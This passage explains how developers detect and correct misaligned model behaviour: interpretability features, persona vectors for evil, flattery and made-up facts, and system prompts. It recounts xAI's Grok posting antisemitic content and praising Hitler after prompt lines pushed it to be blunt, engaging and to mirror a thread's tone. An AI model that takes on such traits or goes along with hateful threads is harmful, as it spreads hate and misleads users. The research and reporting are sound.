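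The same feature was useful as an early warning. It became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, even though the usual tests still found no misaligned answers. Its activity also separated all the misaligned models in the main comparison from the aligned ones. But Wang and colleagues found the feature by studying models they already knew to be misaligned, so a monitor might do worse on a fault nobody had seen before.

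In 2025 Runjin Chen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues tested persona vectors for evil, flattery and made-up facts. Steering a fine-tuned model away from a trait reduced it but could also lower the model's MMLU score. Steering towards the unwanted trait during fine-tuning, then removing the vector, worked better and kept the trait low with little loss on MMLU. Because the vector already supplied the trait, training did less to build it into the weights. A steady MMLU score doesn't rule out changes in other behavior, however.

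A direction that works in one model may do harm in another. Li and colleagues trained one version of a model on insecure code and another on bad medical advice. When they removed the first version's misalignment direction from the second, the second became more misaligned. The directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 (identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones 0), while those for medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. So an engineer correcting a trait by steering has to check the direction on the particular model, even if it worked on a closely related one.

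### Written instructions as a third kind of change

Developers can also change a model's behavior with a *system prompt*, which is text in ordinary language that they place before each conversation. It is an input to the model, but it is stored as part of the product and applies to every user. OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt the night before it began fully withdrawing the GPT-4o update, and the edit reduced much of the harm within hours.

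A system prompt resembles a program in that it consists of separate, readable lines, and a developer can delete one and leave the others. Unlike in a program, no fixed rule determines what each line does. A line's effect depends on how the network's weights respond to it together with the rest of the prompt and whatever the user has written.

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, published antisemitic posts and praised Hitler. xAI said in a statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, that a 7 July update to code Grok relied on had brought back some outdated instructions. The update was live for 16 hours. A change to ordinary software had therefore altered the model's written instructions, which in turn altered its behaviour.

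xAI says it ran experiments to find out which lines were responsible. Willison (2025) reproduces the three that it named:

- One told Grok to be blunt and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- The last told it to reply like a human, keep the reply engaging and not repeat information from the post.

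xAI's explanation is that these lines led Grok to set aside its core values in order to be engaging, and to go along with earlier posts in a thread even when they contained hate speech. The instruction about tone would do little harm under a friendly post, so someone who tested it only on friendly posts would have had no warning. Its wording doesn't mention hatred or politics, and a programmer's habit of asking what else depends on a line gives little help when the answer lies in billions of weights.

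Written instructions still have a practical advantage over weights. xAI could narrow the cause down to three sentences and remove them, which nobody can do with a trait that fine-tuning has spread across a network. But xAI's account may blame the instructions too much. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reproduces a 12 July post in which Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt. He found it surprisingly hard to avoid one political extreme without getting the other, and he blamed the material that went into the underlying model.
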